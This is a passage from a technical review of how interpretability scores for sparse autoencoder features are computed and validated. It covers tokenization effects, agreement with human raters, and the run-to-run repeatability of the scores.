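| BANK | 100% | 0.5 | 5, or lower if the judge separates the senses |
| MIXED | 76% | 0.5 | 2, 3 or 5 |
| Five chess texts, five unrelated texts | 35% | 0.5 | 3 |

Hu and colleagues used their score to test whether features that are easier to tell apart geometrically are also more monosemantic. The rank correlation was 0.71 across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE type, and ranged from 0.37 to 0.93 within individual models. They scored only ten features for each SAE at each layer or image-generation step, so the average for any one SAE is imprecise.

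### Cost and the choice of judge

Intruder detection is the most expensive of the three methods because it needs many prompts per feature. Paulo and Belrose used 50 in their main comparison with human raters. At a true accuracy of 76%, that gives a standard error of 6 percentage points, which is too large to reliably distinguish MIXED from a feature with a rare second meaning. Detection on 100 passages needs 20 prompts. If each prompt costs the same, intruder detection costs about two and a half times as much as detection, but it saves the cost of writing explanations. At the earlier prices for Llama 70B, intruder detection would cost roughly $1,500 per 100,000 features. A rubric rating or a subset count takes one longer prompt per feature. Example embedding scoring is even cheaper because it needs no language-model judge.

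The judge has to be a capable model. Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time on features where people found it 65% of the time. A researcher who used this judge would wrongly conclude that most of the features were uninterpretable.

Intruder detection has a known right answer, so accuracy near 20% on features that people find clear shows that the judge is weak. Ratings and subset counts don't reveal a weak judge this way, because one that gives almost everything a 4 still produces respectable averages. A simple control is to mix in sets of passages drawn at random from different features. A good judge should give most of these sets a 1 on the rubric, and their average subset count shows how large a group the judge finds by chance.

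## How tokenization changes the scores

Every score described so far starts from text that the studied model's tokenizer has already split into tokens. Where it splits the text depends on its training text and on conventions for spaces, capitals and digits. Two features with the same meaning can therefore get different scores just because one tokenizer keeps a word whole and another splits it.

### Merging the variants of a word

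Token entropy is the most exposed, because it counts every token ID as a separate item. A researcher can remove the effect of capitals, spaces and split words by merging variants before computing the shares:

1. Decode the whole passage and record which characters each token covers. Decoding IDs one by one can fail, because some tokenizers split a rare character into several bytes.
2. Rejoin split words by assigning each active token to the word that contains it. If several pieces of one word are active, keep only the highest activation, so that a word doesn't count for more because it has more pieces.
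3. Strip spaces and any mark that the tokenizer uses for the start of a word.
4. Fold capitals to lower case.
5. Add up the activation for each resulting word and compute the entropy as before.

Rejoining tokens into words comes before stripping spaces because the spaces show where words begin. Languages written without spaces, such as Chinese, need a separate program to find the words. Cho and colleagues also group inflected forms, so the entropy of the feature with 90% of its activation on " bank" and 10% on " banks" would fall from 0.47 bits to 0.

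The last row of the table adds an invented feature that is active on the word piece "ani" in ten different words.

| Feature | Entropy of token IDs (bits) | Entropy after merging (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| BANK | 0 | 0 |
| LONDON | 2.32 | 0 |
| LATE | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| MIXED | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| The piece "ani" | 0 | 3.32 |

Merging corrects the score for LONDON, but BANK stays at 0 even though it has two senses, and LATE still ties with MIXED. Stripping spaces and folding case cannot raise the entropy, because they only combine shares. The drop equals the activation-weighted average of the entropy among each word's variants, so it measures how much of the score came from spelling conventions. Rejoining word pieces can change the entropy in either direction, as the "ani" example shows.

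Merging also destroys information that some features track. After case folding, the month "May" and the verb "may" are the same item, so a feature active equally on both drops from 1 bit to 0. Other features respond to only part of a word. The blog post *Tokenized SAEs* includes a manual classification of the first 25 features of one dictionary and lists four of this kind, including two for a word's second token and one for a single letter in a Polish word. It is best to report both entropies and to read some examples when the two values differ a lot.

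### Words in several pieces

Most language models process text from left to right, so a feature for a word with several pieces may become active only on the last piece. If a tokenizer splits " belated" into " bel" and "ated", the LATE feature would probably be active on "ated", because after " bel" the word could still be something else.

This lowers simulation scores even when the explanation is perfect. If every word that activates LATE had two pieces and the simulator predicted activation on both, half of its predicted activations would be wrong. The score would be √(0.5 × 1) = 0.71, using the approximation r ≈ √(precision × recall). With three pieces per word, it would be 0.58. A simulator that always chose the first piece would score about 0.

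If a feature for being overdue activates on the "ated" in "belated", a fuzzing scorer would see only "ated" marked and might answer that this fragment does not express being overdue. An explainer that sees the same marks might describe the feature as "words ending in -ated". Detection avoids the problem at the scoring stage because it shows passages without marks. Fuzzing can avoid it by extending each mark to the whole word. The non-activating items need the same change, since otherwise the scorer could separate the two groups by whether the marks cover complete words. Features that respond to the word piece itself still need the original marks.

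The scorer also has its own tokenizer. Simulation requires one prediction per token of the studied model, so the prompt must show those tokens separately. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen puts each token in brackets with its index and tells the scorer that any space inside the brackets belongs to the token. The prompt therefore presents words as numbered fragments, an unusual form of text that probably makes the task harder.

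If the scorer predicts on its own tokens, researchers have to align them by character position with the tokens of the model being studied. For a small scorer trained on GPT-2 features, Chen matched each GPT-2 token to the scorer's first overlapping word piece. When two GPT-2 tokens fall within the same piece, they get the same prediction, even if the feature is active on only one of them.

Converting tokens to text and back can damage the text. Chen joined stored snippets into longer passages and tokenized them again, and 359 of the 392 passages ended up with garbled characters. Storing the original text with character positions avoids this.

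### What a text embedder sees

Embedding scores don't use the studied model's token IDs, but they have the opposite weakness because the active token hardly affects them. An off-the-shelf embedder returns one vector for a whole passage. Suppose it averaged 32 token vectors of equal length, with the vectors for different tokens at right angles to each other. Two passages that shared only the active token would have a cosine similarity of 1/32, or 0.03, while two that shared ten tokens about a common topic would have 0.31. Real embedders combine tokens in more complicated ways, but they are also trained to represent the meaning of the whole passage.

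Marking the active token doesn't solve this. Paulo and Belrose marked it with double angle brackets, as they did for language-model judges, but note that an embedder is unlikely to interpret the brackets correctly. It gets no instructions, and its training data probably didn't include brackets used this way.

A shorter window would give the active token more weight, but it would remove context that the feature may depend on. A researcher could instead use the embedder's internal vector for the active word rather than its vector for the passage. That vector reflects both the word and its surroundings, so it might separate the two senses of BANK, but the researcher would first have to check it against human ratings.

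### The special start token

Many models are normally run with a special token at the start of every text. Leaving it out can badly distort the activations on which every score depends. Chen recomputed the activations of GPT-2 features on snippets from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features with their examples and explanations. The median per-feature correlation between the recomputed and stored activations was 0.082 without the start token and 0.978 with it.

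Omitting the start token distorts the scores through its effect on the first position. The first ordinary token then gets an activity vector 29.4 times the median length of the others, and a median of 84% of the SAE's total activation falls on it. Excluding that position restored the correlation to 0.985, even without the start token.

A careless recomputation could make BANK look like the least focused of the four invented features. If 84% of its activation fell on the ten different tokens that open its passages and only 16% on " bank", its entropy would rise from 0 to 3.42 bits, above LATE's 3.32. Its fuzzing and intruder detection scores would also get worse, because the marks would fall on arbitrary opening words.

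It is safest to run the model exactly as it ran when the SAE was trained, and then leave special tokens out of the scoring. A scoring package's defaults are worth checking. For example, according to Chen, delphi, EleutherAI's package for explaining and scoring features, omits the start token. A quick test is to recompute a few stored activations and confirm that they match.

### How many features follow tokens

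These effects matter because many features appear to depend on particular tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimate that between 35% and 45% of the features in a widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 small mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs, with some features in both groups. In layer 8, 76% of the features responded to at least one token presented alone after the start token. A minority responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and on inspection these features looked more semantic.

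The paper gives two reasons. Even in deeper layers, a model's activations at a given position resemble those that the last few tokens would produce alone. Some short sequences also appear more than a million times as often as others in the training text, so an SAE reduces its error most by learning the common ones first.

Other definitions give very different numbers. Cho and colleagues examined SAEs from the same family on GPT2-Small and found only 364 single-token features among 294,912, or 0.1%. They count a feature only if one word and its variants fill at least 60% of the feature's top 20 slots and the strongest activation clearly exceeds the second. A feature shared by several common tokens can respond to each of them in isolation and still fail this test. They also require the token to begin with a space, which excludes word pieces. Without that condition, the count is 4,227.

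By the strict definition, single-token features are also rarer in larger models. Their number equals 1.48% of the width of one layer's dictionary in GPT2-Small and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. For some SAEs on Llama models, the same detector found almost none, but a second detector based on decoder directions found 2,872 across 32 layers, so a low count may mean that the detector missed some. A looser measure gives high percentages in newer models too. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, 30 tokens accounted for more than half of the activation in 30% to 78% of the top-ranked candidate features, depending on the setting.

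Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is to give the SAE a table with one learned vector wₜ for each token t, and to add that vector to the reconstruction:

x ≈ b + wₜ + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

The table accounts for the current token, so the features can specialize in context. The encoder doesn't change. These tokenized SAEs reconstructed activity as well as ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features, and fewer than 5% of their features were active on any single token in isolation. In a small blind rating, average complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one SAE design and from 1.1 to 2.9 for another, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep semantics). Consistency rose for the first design and fell slightly for the second. Dooms and Wilhelm call these ratings preliminary because they cover only 20 features. The *Tokenized SAEs* post also reports that the method usually leaves more dead features.

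A tokenized SAE could easily have a lower average score than an ordinary SAE, because it has fewer of the single-token features that score well. A fair comparison would also assess its token lookup table, which stores part of what the ordinary SAE represents with features.

### SAEs that read longer spans

Chunk-level SAEs go further and give up the single token as the unit. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, average a model's activity over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens and encode that average once. They compare three designs:

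- Mean-Chunk reconstructs the chunk's own average.
- Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighboring chunk from the same document, which the model processes separately.
- Joint-Chunk does both, with half of the dictionary reserved for features that serve both tasks.

Token entropy, fuzzing and simulation don't apply to a feature that has no active token. Detection and embedding scores still work, and embedding scores suit this kind of feature because they emphasize context. Intruder detection would work without the marks that usually highlight active tokens.

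Wang and colleagues test explanations with a form of detection. They test 1,000 features per method, using four active and four inactive contexts of 128 tokens for each feature. Their score is the harmonic mean of the share of active contexts accepted, r₊, and the share of inactive ones rejected, r₋, or 2r₊r₋/(r₊ + r₋). A scorer that always gives the same answer gets 0 on this measure and 0.5 on balanced accuracy. MIXED with the explanation "chess" would get 0.67 on this measure and 0.75 on balanced accuracy.

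A second measure is the share of features that are high-level. A feature counts as high-level if at least six of ten strong contexts, all from different documents, share a concept that a surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, is not enough to identify. On a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's features passed, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary token-level SAE. This measures abstraction more than interpretability, since LONDON would probably fail even though it is clear.

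The features also depended less on particular words. When the researchers removed cue words from passages in which a model revises its reasoning, Mean-Chunk still detected 66% of the revisions, while both token-level SAEs detected under 5%. When they searched for passages from the same document with few words in common, Cross-Chunk ranked the right one in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the better token-level SAE. This is good evidence that the unit of text affects what an SAE learns. Chunking doesn't remove the tokenizer's influence, however, because chunk length is still counted in tokens.

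### Other languages and scripts

A fixed number of tokens holds less text in languages that the tokenizer splits into more tokens per word. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used the Gemma-3-27B tokenizer to count tokens per word in translations of the same 300 sentences. The last column of the table converts these counts to the 32-token windows that intruder detection uses.

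| Language and script | Tokens per word | Words in a 32-token window |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.24 | 26 |
| Russian, Cyrillic | 1.88 | 17 |
| Serbian, Latin | 1.98 | 16 |
| Serbian, Cyrillic | 2.26 | 14 |

A judge comparing Serbian passages in Cyrillic therefore sees about half as many words as one comparing English passages. This probably makes intruder detection harder, but not every score has to fall. For example, the active word contributes more to the embedding of a shorter text. Chen also found that one scorer's simulation scores were 0.08 higher with 17-token windows than with 64-token windows around the same activations. Defining windows by words or characters would make the amount of text more comparable.

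Serbian is useful for studying tokenization because people write it in two alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other without changing a word. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), a smaller study of 30 sentence sets, compared the features active on the two versions, which reportedly share no tokens. The Jaccard overlap averaged 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Overlap for the same sentence rose from 0.50 in the smallest Gemma model to 0.65 in the largest. Many features therefore stay active when all the tokens change. But both Serbian studies read features only at a sentence's final token, which is probably a full stop in most cases, so they provide little evidence about features active on the words themselves.

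Explanations transferred less well than the overlap suggests. In the larger study, Karne selected features that had explanations describing content and were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase. In a late layer, these features were inactive on 7.3% of English paraphrases, 25.6% of Serbian versions in Latin script and 34.6% of those in Cyrillic. A detection test on English text alone would not reveal the higher rates in Serbian.

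Tokenization is one possible cause of the gap between the scripts, but Cyrillic Serbian is probably also rarer in the training data. Karne found that the difference in token count explained only about 3% of the variance in feature overlap, and concluded that tokenization isn't an important cause. That conclusion goes too far, because two versions with the same number of tokens can still consist of entirely different tokens, and because the analysis covers feature overlap, not the failures of the explanations.

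*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa et al., 2025) found 540 features in Llama 3.2 1B that were each specific to one of 15 languages. Their median scores were 0.75 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, close to the usual values. These scores don't isolate the tokenizer's effect, because each language has its own features and differences between languages could come from the features as easily as from the tokenizer.

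### An experiment that changes only the tokenizer

No published study appears to have scored features on models that differ only in their tokenizer. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) covers 123 models and 54 tokenizers, and finds that the choice of tokenizer affects how well models predict text in every language, especially languages with little training data. It does not measure how interpretable the models' features are.

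The models for such an experiment already exist. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, released 14 models with the same architecture, data sources and initialization but different tokenizers. Each has about a billion parameters and was trained on English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. An experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Choose several of the models, including the one that reads single bytes, and record their activity at the same layer on the same documents.
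2. Train SAEs of equal width on each model with several random seeds. Do this once with an equal number of active features per token and once with an equal number per character, because a finer tokenizer gives the same text more tokens.
3. Score the features in each tokenizer's own units, with unmerged IDs, 32-token windows and marks on single tokens.
4. Score the same features again in shared units, with merged words, windows of equal text length and marks on whole words. Keep the explainer, scorer and embedder fixed throughout.
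5. Compare the differences between tokenizers with the differences between seeds, separately for each language.

A difference that appears in step 3 but disappears in step 4 comes from the scoring. One that remains in step 4 probably reflects what the models and SAEs have learned, but the amount of training text may confound the comparison. Every TokSuite model was trained on about 100 billion tokens, which is roughly 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level tokenizer and 471 gigabytes for Gemma-2's. Altıntaş and colleagues also trained four models on equal amounts of text, and repeating the experiment on those would show how much the amount of text matters.

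## How well the scores agree with human ratings

An automated score can replace human judges only if it ranks features roughly as they would. Researchers usually check this by correlating the score with a human measure across features. The correlation depends on the score, but also on how many people judged each feature, how much the features differed in clarity, and whether the people and the machine did the same task, so correlations from different studies are hard to compare directly.

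### Images

The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) has the largest validation. It uses image similarity to solve the two-alternative image task. The human answers used for comparison come from an earlier study by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which about 30 crowd workers judged each of 767 units in nine vision models. Workers first had to pass practice trials, and each session had five obvious trials mixed in with the 40 real ones to catch inattentive workers.

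Across these units, Zimmermann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between MIS and the share of correct human answers. This is near the maximum, because 30 answers give only an imprecise measure of a unit's clarity. If people would choose correctly 80% of the time in the long run, the share correct in a sample of 30 answers has a standard error of 7 percentage points. The researchers simulated such samples and estimated that even a perfect score would reach a correlation of only 0.82, a limit called the noise ceiling.

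The correlation for per-model averages was 0.98, across 14 combinations of model and test setting. Averaging over dozens of units removes most of the noise in the human answers, so this higher figure doesn't mean MIS is more accurate for models than for units. Dividing the unit-level correlation of 0.80 by its ceiling of 0.82 also gives 0.98.

The researchers then made predictions before collecting new human data. In each of two networks, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest MIS, which averaged 0.99, and the 42 with the lowest, which averaged 0.63 in one network and 0.59 in the other. As predicted, 236 new participants did best on the high-MIS units and worst on the low-MIS units, with randomly chosen units in between. This is stronger evidence than the first correlation, because a lucky fit to existing data couldn't have produced it.

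The correlation in the new data was 0.85. It looks like an improvement, and it even exceeds the earlier ceiling, but choosing extreme units raises any correlation. If the standard deviation of the scores changes by a factor u and the relationship otherwise stays the same, a correlation r becomes

r′ = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²·r²)

With r = 0.80, a sample with twice the spread would give 0.94, and one with half the spread would give 0.55.

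Both MIS and the human task used images from the extremes of a unit's activation range, so their agreement doesn't show whether they would also agree on weaker activations. The units were also neurons and channels rather than SAE features.

Dreyer and colleagues compared their embedding measures with the judgments of more than 218 crowd workers, again using ordinary units of image classifiers. For the clarity measure, workers rated how easily they could see a common theme in a unit's ten strongest image patches, and chose the clearer of two sets. For the polysemanticity measure, they looked at 20 patches and reported whether they saw no theme, one, two, or three or more. Dreyer and colleagues report correlations above 0.74 between the measures and the workers' answers.

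An answer of "no common theme" counted as halfway between one meaning and several, so a unit in which nobody saw a theme got the same human score as one whose viewers split evenly between those two answers. This makes the polysemanticity result harder to interpret for noisy units.

A third experiment tested whether embeddings capture the similarity between units. Participants saw three sets of images, two of them from the same unit, and had to find the odd one out. The researchers kept only 59 of 108 results. They dropped participants with low accuracy and those whose confidence didn't fall as the sets became more similar. The second filter probably raised agreement, because it kept people whose answers already followed the expected pattern.

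Embeddings were more than 97% accurate at identifying the odd set, compared with 85.6% for people. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that computed measures may be more reliable than humans, though they add that crowd workers often hurry. Higher accuracy is not clearly an advantage for a score meant to replace human judges, because a feature could score well for a pattern that people can't see.

### Text

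The main text comparison uses the 56 SAE features on which Paulo and Belrose did the intruder task themselves. They correlated their own accuracy with four automated scores for the same features. The fuzzing and detection scores here are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Automated score | Correlation with human intruder accuracy | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection by a language model | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.90 |
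| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.52 to 0.81 |
| Detection | 0.50 | 0.27 to 0.67 |
| Example embedding scoring | 0.48 | 0.25 to 0.66 |

The intervals are wide and partly overlap, but all four methods scored the same features, so the comparison is more precise than the intervals suggest. A standard test for correlations that share a variable gives p ≈ 0.01 for the judge's lead over fuzzing and p ≈ 0.02 for fuzzing's lead over detection. Detection and example embeddings are effectively tied.

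The judge had an advantage because it did the same task as the people. Fuzzing and detection are different tasks, and their scores also depend on the quality of an explanation. Only the people, the judge and the fuzzing scorer could use marks on the active tokens. If the human task had been to read an explanation and pick the matching passages, detection might have done better. The 0.84 is good evidence that a language model can replace a person in the intruder task, but much weaker evidence that this task is the best measure of interpretability.

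The raters had also designed the test, and they may notice patterns that others would miss. On a smaller set of 40 features, with three to five prompts each, two human raters' scores correlated at 0.87. The scores from the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correlated at 0.86 with one rater's and 0.69 with the other's. If the two people had seen different prompts, chance variation across so few prompts would probably have kept their correlation near 0.6. They probably saw the same ones, in which case the 0.87 partly reflects agreement on which prompts were easy.

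In the main comparison, people saw 10 to 20 prompts per feature. If their scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, the noise ceiling would be about 0.90, and the judge's agreement with them would be fairly close to that ceiling.

The choice of judge affected the level of the scores more than the ranking of features. The correlation was 0.83 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.77 for Llama 3.1 70B, and still 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B, though the 8B model rarely found the intruder. People also found most features clearer than Claude did. Paulo and Belrose welcome this because it suggests that the judge isn't relying on convoluted patterns that people would miss. But correlation doesn't measure differences in level, so a judge's accuracy of 60% doesn't mean that people would also be right 60% of the time.

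### High match rates and modest correlations

Papers that introduce a new kind of SAE often include a small check of their language-model judge against people, and many report an agreement rate instead of a correlation. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a method that discourages an SAE from dividing one concept among several features, reports both. Three annotators each wrote explanations for 30 features and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate each one. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time, but the resulting feature scores correlated at only 0.74 on average, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 for individual annotators.

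Both figures can be right because the scores hardly vary. In the paper's main experiments, four of the five kinds of SAE averaged about 0.92, or roughly one error in 15 predictions. When most features have zero, one or two errors, a single mismatch can change a feature's rank a lot. The following invented example has 30 features and 12 mismatches.

| Judge's correct predictions (of 15) | Features | Annotator has one more | Annotator has the same | Annotator has one fewer |
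|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 14 | 14 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 13 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

The judge and the annotator agree on 438 of 450 predictions (97.3%), but their scores correlate at only 0.67. With the same number of mismatches, the correlation would be about 0.98 if the judge's scores had a standard deviation of three correct predictions.

The match rate supports using GPT-5-mini to read individual passages, but the correlation is the relevant measure for ranking features. With 30 features, a correlation of 0.74 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.52 to 0.87.

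The check is also too small to support a ranking of the SAEs. The four best average between 0.912 and 0.924, a range of 0.012. Twelve mismatches in random directions give the average difference between judge and annotator a standard error of 0.008, so a bias as large as that range could easily go undetected with only one annotator. This matters mainly for readers who want to use the scores to choose the best SAE, since Jin and colleagues claim only that their method leaves interpretability about the same.

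Zeng and colleagues had people and GPT-4o rate the same 100 features on a rubric from 1 to 5. The ratings were identical for 91 features, one point apart for seven and two points apart for two. Some of these matches would occur by chance because high ratings are so common. A hypothetical distribution in which 65% of features get a 5, 20% a 4, 10% a 3, 4% a 2 and 1% a 1 has an average of 4.44, the same as ScopeSAE's. Two raters who drew their ratings at random from this distribution would agree on 47% of features, well below the observed 91%.

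A similar check by Shi and colleagues is less informative. They report that ratings by people and GPT-4o differed by less than two points for most of 100 RouteSAE features. But most features get a 4 or a 5, so a judge that always answered 4 would also usually be less than two points from the human rating.

Both papers also compare how often people and GPT-4o chose each category of feature. In the ScopeSAE study, people assigned the four trigger types to 31%, 42%, 8% and 19% of the features, and GPT-4o assigned them to 33%, 38%, 6% and 23%. These similar totals don't establish agreement on individual features, because the same percentages could occur even if people and GPT-4o disagreed about all 100 features.

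| Study | What people judged | Raters | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues, existing data | 767 units of vision models, two-alternative task | about 30 crowd workers per unit | r = 0.80 per unit, 0.98 per model |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, follow-up | 168 units with extreme MIS, same task | 236 crowd workers | r = 0.85 |
| Dreyer and colleagues | units of image classifiers, ratings and choices | over 218 crowd workers | r above 0.74 |
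| Paulo and Belrose | 56 SAE features, intruder task | the researchers | r = 0.84 for the judge, 0.48 to 0.69 for other scores |
| Jin and colleagues | 30 SAE features, prediction from an explanation | three annotators | 97.3% match, r = 0.74 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 100 SAE features, 1–5 rubric | human annotators | 91% identical ratings |
| Shi and colleagues | 100 SAE features, 1–5 rubric | human annotators | most ratings less than two points apart |

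Token entropy is missing from the table because none of these studies compared it with human ratings. A first test would take little work, since Paulo and Belrose's 56 features already have human scores and entropy can be computed from their activations alone.

### When experts' explanations score lower

Scores can also disagree with people about which explanation is better. In a post on the online forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three sources of explanations for 27 features of an SAE on Gemma-2-2B. The sources were delphi, EleutherAI's standard pipeline; an agent that could test its hypotheses by writing new text and steering the model; and a group of interpretability researchers with similar tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated explanations and scored all of them.

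| Source of the explanations | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The post's summary compares 58% for the experts with 82% and 84% for the automated methods, but the first figure is a detection score and the others are averages. On the same measures, the experts were 16 points behind delphi in average score and 27 behind in detection. They were almost level with delphi on the embedding score, which doesn't require a language model to treat the explanation as a rule and apply it.

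Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the scorer penalizes careful explanations. The experts tried to cover weak activations, exceptions and effects on the model's output, and these qualifications seem to have made the scorer less accurate. In one persuasive example, Delphi described a feature as responding to the phrase "so far" and scored 97.5% on detection. The experts' explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. An accurate scorer would still have accepted every passage with "so far", and the extra phrases are too rare to cause many false alarms in random text. Most of the gap therefore probably came from the way the scorer applied the longer explanation.

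In another case, the experts wrote that a feature predicts a next token related to applications. Their explanation scored 55%, while delphi's description of an input pattern scored 85.5%. Detection is a poor test of the experts' explanation because it doesn't measure a feature's effects on the output.

However, the claim that the experts' explanations were better rests on criteria that Parkhamchuk and Payne chose, because nobody tested whether people could predict the features better from them. The agent could check its score and revise, whereas the experts wrote to satisfy the criteria. Explanations in Claude Haiku 4.5's own style may also be easier for it to apply. Human authorship alone doesn't seem to be the problem, because the human explanations in Paulo and colleagues' study did about as well on fuzzing as those of the best model.

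Researchers could settle this by giving both sets of explanations to people who haven't seen the features and having them do the detection test. If they predict better from the experts' explanations, the scorer is wrong.

Parkhamchuk and Payne also reviewed delphi's explanations for the first 50 features of the same SAE by hand and found that 19 failed at least one of their criteria. Of these, seven were too broad or too narrow, seven missed that the feature was mainly about the output, two were factually wrong, and three were hard to read. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the one with the highest score beat both delphi and the agent.

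The scores may still be useful for ranking features, since delphi's scores and the agent's correlated at 0.81 across the 27 features. Scores also varied with the share of a feature's activation that fell on its most common token, a simple measure related to token entropy. The best available explanation averaged 91.6% for the five features with at least half of their activation on one token, and 76.7% for the five with less than a tenth. This is only indirect evidence about entropy, because it uses explanation scores instead of human ratings and covers ten features.

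### A precedent from topic models

Topic model researchers had a similar dispute. To avoid the cost of word intrusion tests, they adopted automated coherence scores, which measure how often a topic's top words occur together in a reference collection. They had developed these scores for older statistical models. Newer neural models then scored higher, and papers presented this as progress.

In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) used human judges to compare one older topic model with two neural ones, through both direct ratings and word intrusion. In some cases, one model came out ahead on the automated scores but no model did in the human results.

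Feature scores could fail in the same way. Paulo and Belrose's correlations come from four SAEs of one design, all trained on one small language model. A different design may produce features that an automated judge and a person rate differently, and the risk is greatest when researchers have tuned the design to raise the score. Zimmermann and colleagues hope that MIS will let researchers optimize networks for interpretability directly. Anyone who does this should repeat the human test on the optimized network, because the original correlation may not hold for it.

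### How to run a validation

1. Choose a human task that fits the claim. The intruder task suits a claim about coherence. For a claim that features have a single meaning, ask people how many meanings they see. For a claim about explanations, have people predict activations from them.
2. Divide the score's range into five equal bands and draw 20 features from each, including features that a filter would normally remove. For the overall correlation, weight each band by its share of the dictionary, since an even spread would otherwise inflate the result.
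3. Recruit several raters per feature who didn't design the score and don't know its values. Give them different draws of examples, so that their agreement reflects the feature and not one easy set of passages.
4. Estimate the noise ceiling. Randomly split the human answers for each feature into two halves and correlate the halves across features. If that correlation is h, the reliability of all the answers together is 2h / (1 + h), and the ceiling is its square root. With h = 0.5, the reliability is 0.67 and the ceiling is 0.82.
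5. Report the correlation across features within each model, and separately the correlation across model averages. A score can rank models well without being able to rank the features inside any of them. Give intervals for both. With 100 features, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval from about 0.72 to 0.86.
6. If people and judge use the same scale, report the average difference between them as well, because a correlation doesn't reveal a judge that is consistently too strict or too generous.
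7. Score the same features with a cheap alternative, such as token entropy or example embeddings. An expensive judge is worth paying for only if it agrees with people clearly better than the cheap score does.

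## Whether scores repeat, and whether the test gives its answers away

A score that agrees with human raters once may still change when someone reruns the pipeline, and a scorer may find the right answers without using the explanation. Two studies from 2026 check explanation-based scores for these faults. Van der Ben and colleagues scored features repeatedly while changing one setting at a time. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* applies simple rules to the test items without using the explanation or the text. Gerasimov and colleagues study the separate question of whether the same features reappear when researchers retrain an SAE with another random seed.

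### Two measures of repeatability

The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares the differences between features with the changes in a single feature's score from run to run:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

If the features' true scores and the run-to-run noise both have a standard deviation of 0.10, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.5. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, call reliability below 0.5 evidently poor, because the unwanted variance is larger than the variance of interest. They add that whether a value is good enough should depend on the intended use. Van der Ben and colleagues count 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate and anything higher as good.

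Top-k overlap is useful to people who only want the best features. It compares the k highest-scoring features from each of two runs, dividing the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one. Two random lists drawn from N features would have an overlap of about k/(2N − k), and the lift is the observed overlap divided by that. With 250 features and lists of ten, one shared feature gives a lift of 2.6, five give 16, and identical lists give 49.

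### Four scores under four kinds of change

Van der Ben and colleagues tested simulation, detection, fuzzing and FADE's purity on SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B. They changed four things separately:

- the corpus: the Pile (the SAEs' training text), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code
- the draw: five random samples of ten passages from each feature's 100 strongest
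- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording: the original explanation or one of three paraphrases

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The table gives the ICC for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
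| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Except for fuzzing, the scores repeat fairly well when only the explanation changes, but poorly when the passages change. One Pythia feature shows why the passages are the more likely source of the noise. The explainer described it in nearly the same words in all five draws, as algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Checking that explanations stay similar therefore can't replace rerunning the scores.

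### Why the draws disagree

The negative ICC seems to come from shifts in the overall level of scores between draws, rather than from a second draw reversing the ranking of features. The published average simulation scores on Pythia-160M were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws, and the averages on Apertus-8B rose and fell in almost exactly the same pattern. Something about each draw must have moved nearly all the features' scores together, possibly a shared random seed that picked the same ranks from every feature's list of 100 passages.

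Liljequist and colleagues warn that the classical ICC, the version used here for draws, is misleading when whole runs shift in this way, because it treats the shift as noise in each feature. They recommend also reporting a version that ignores such shifts. A rough estimate of that version from the published averages and standard deviations is 0.12 for simulation on Pythia-160M and 0.04 on Apertus-8B. The ranking of features therefore hardly repeats, though it is not reversed.

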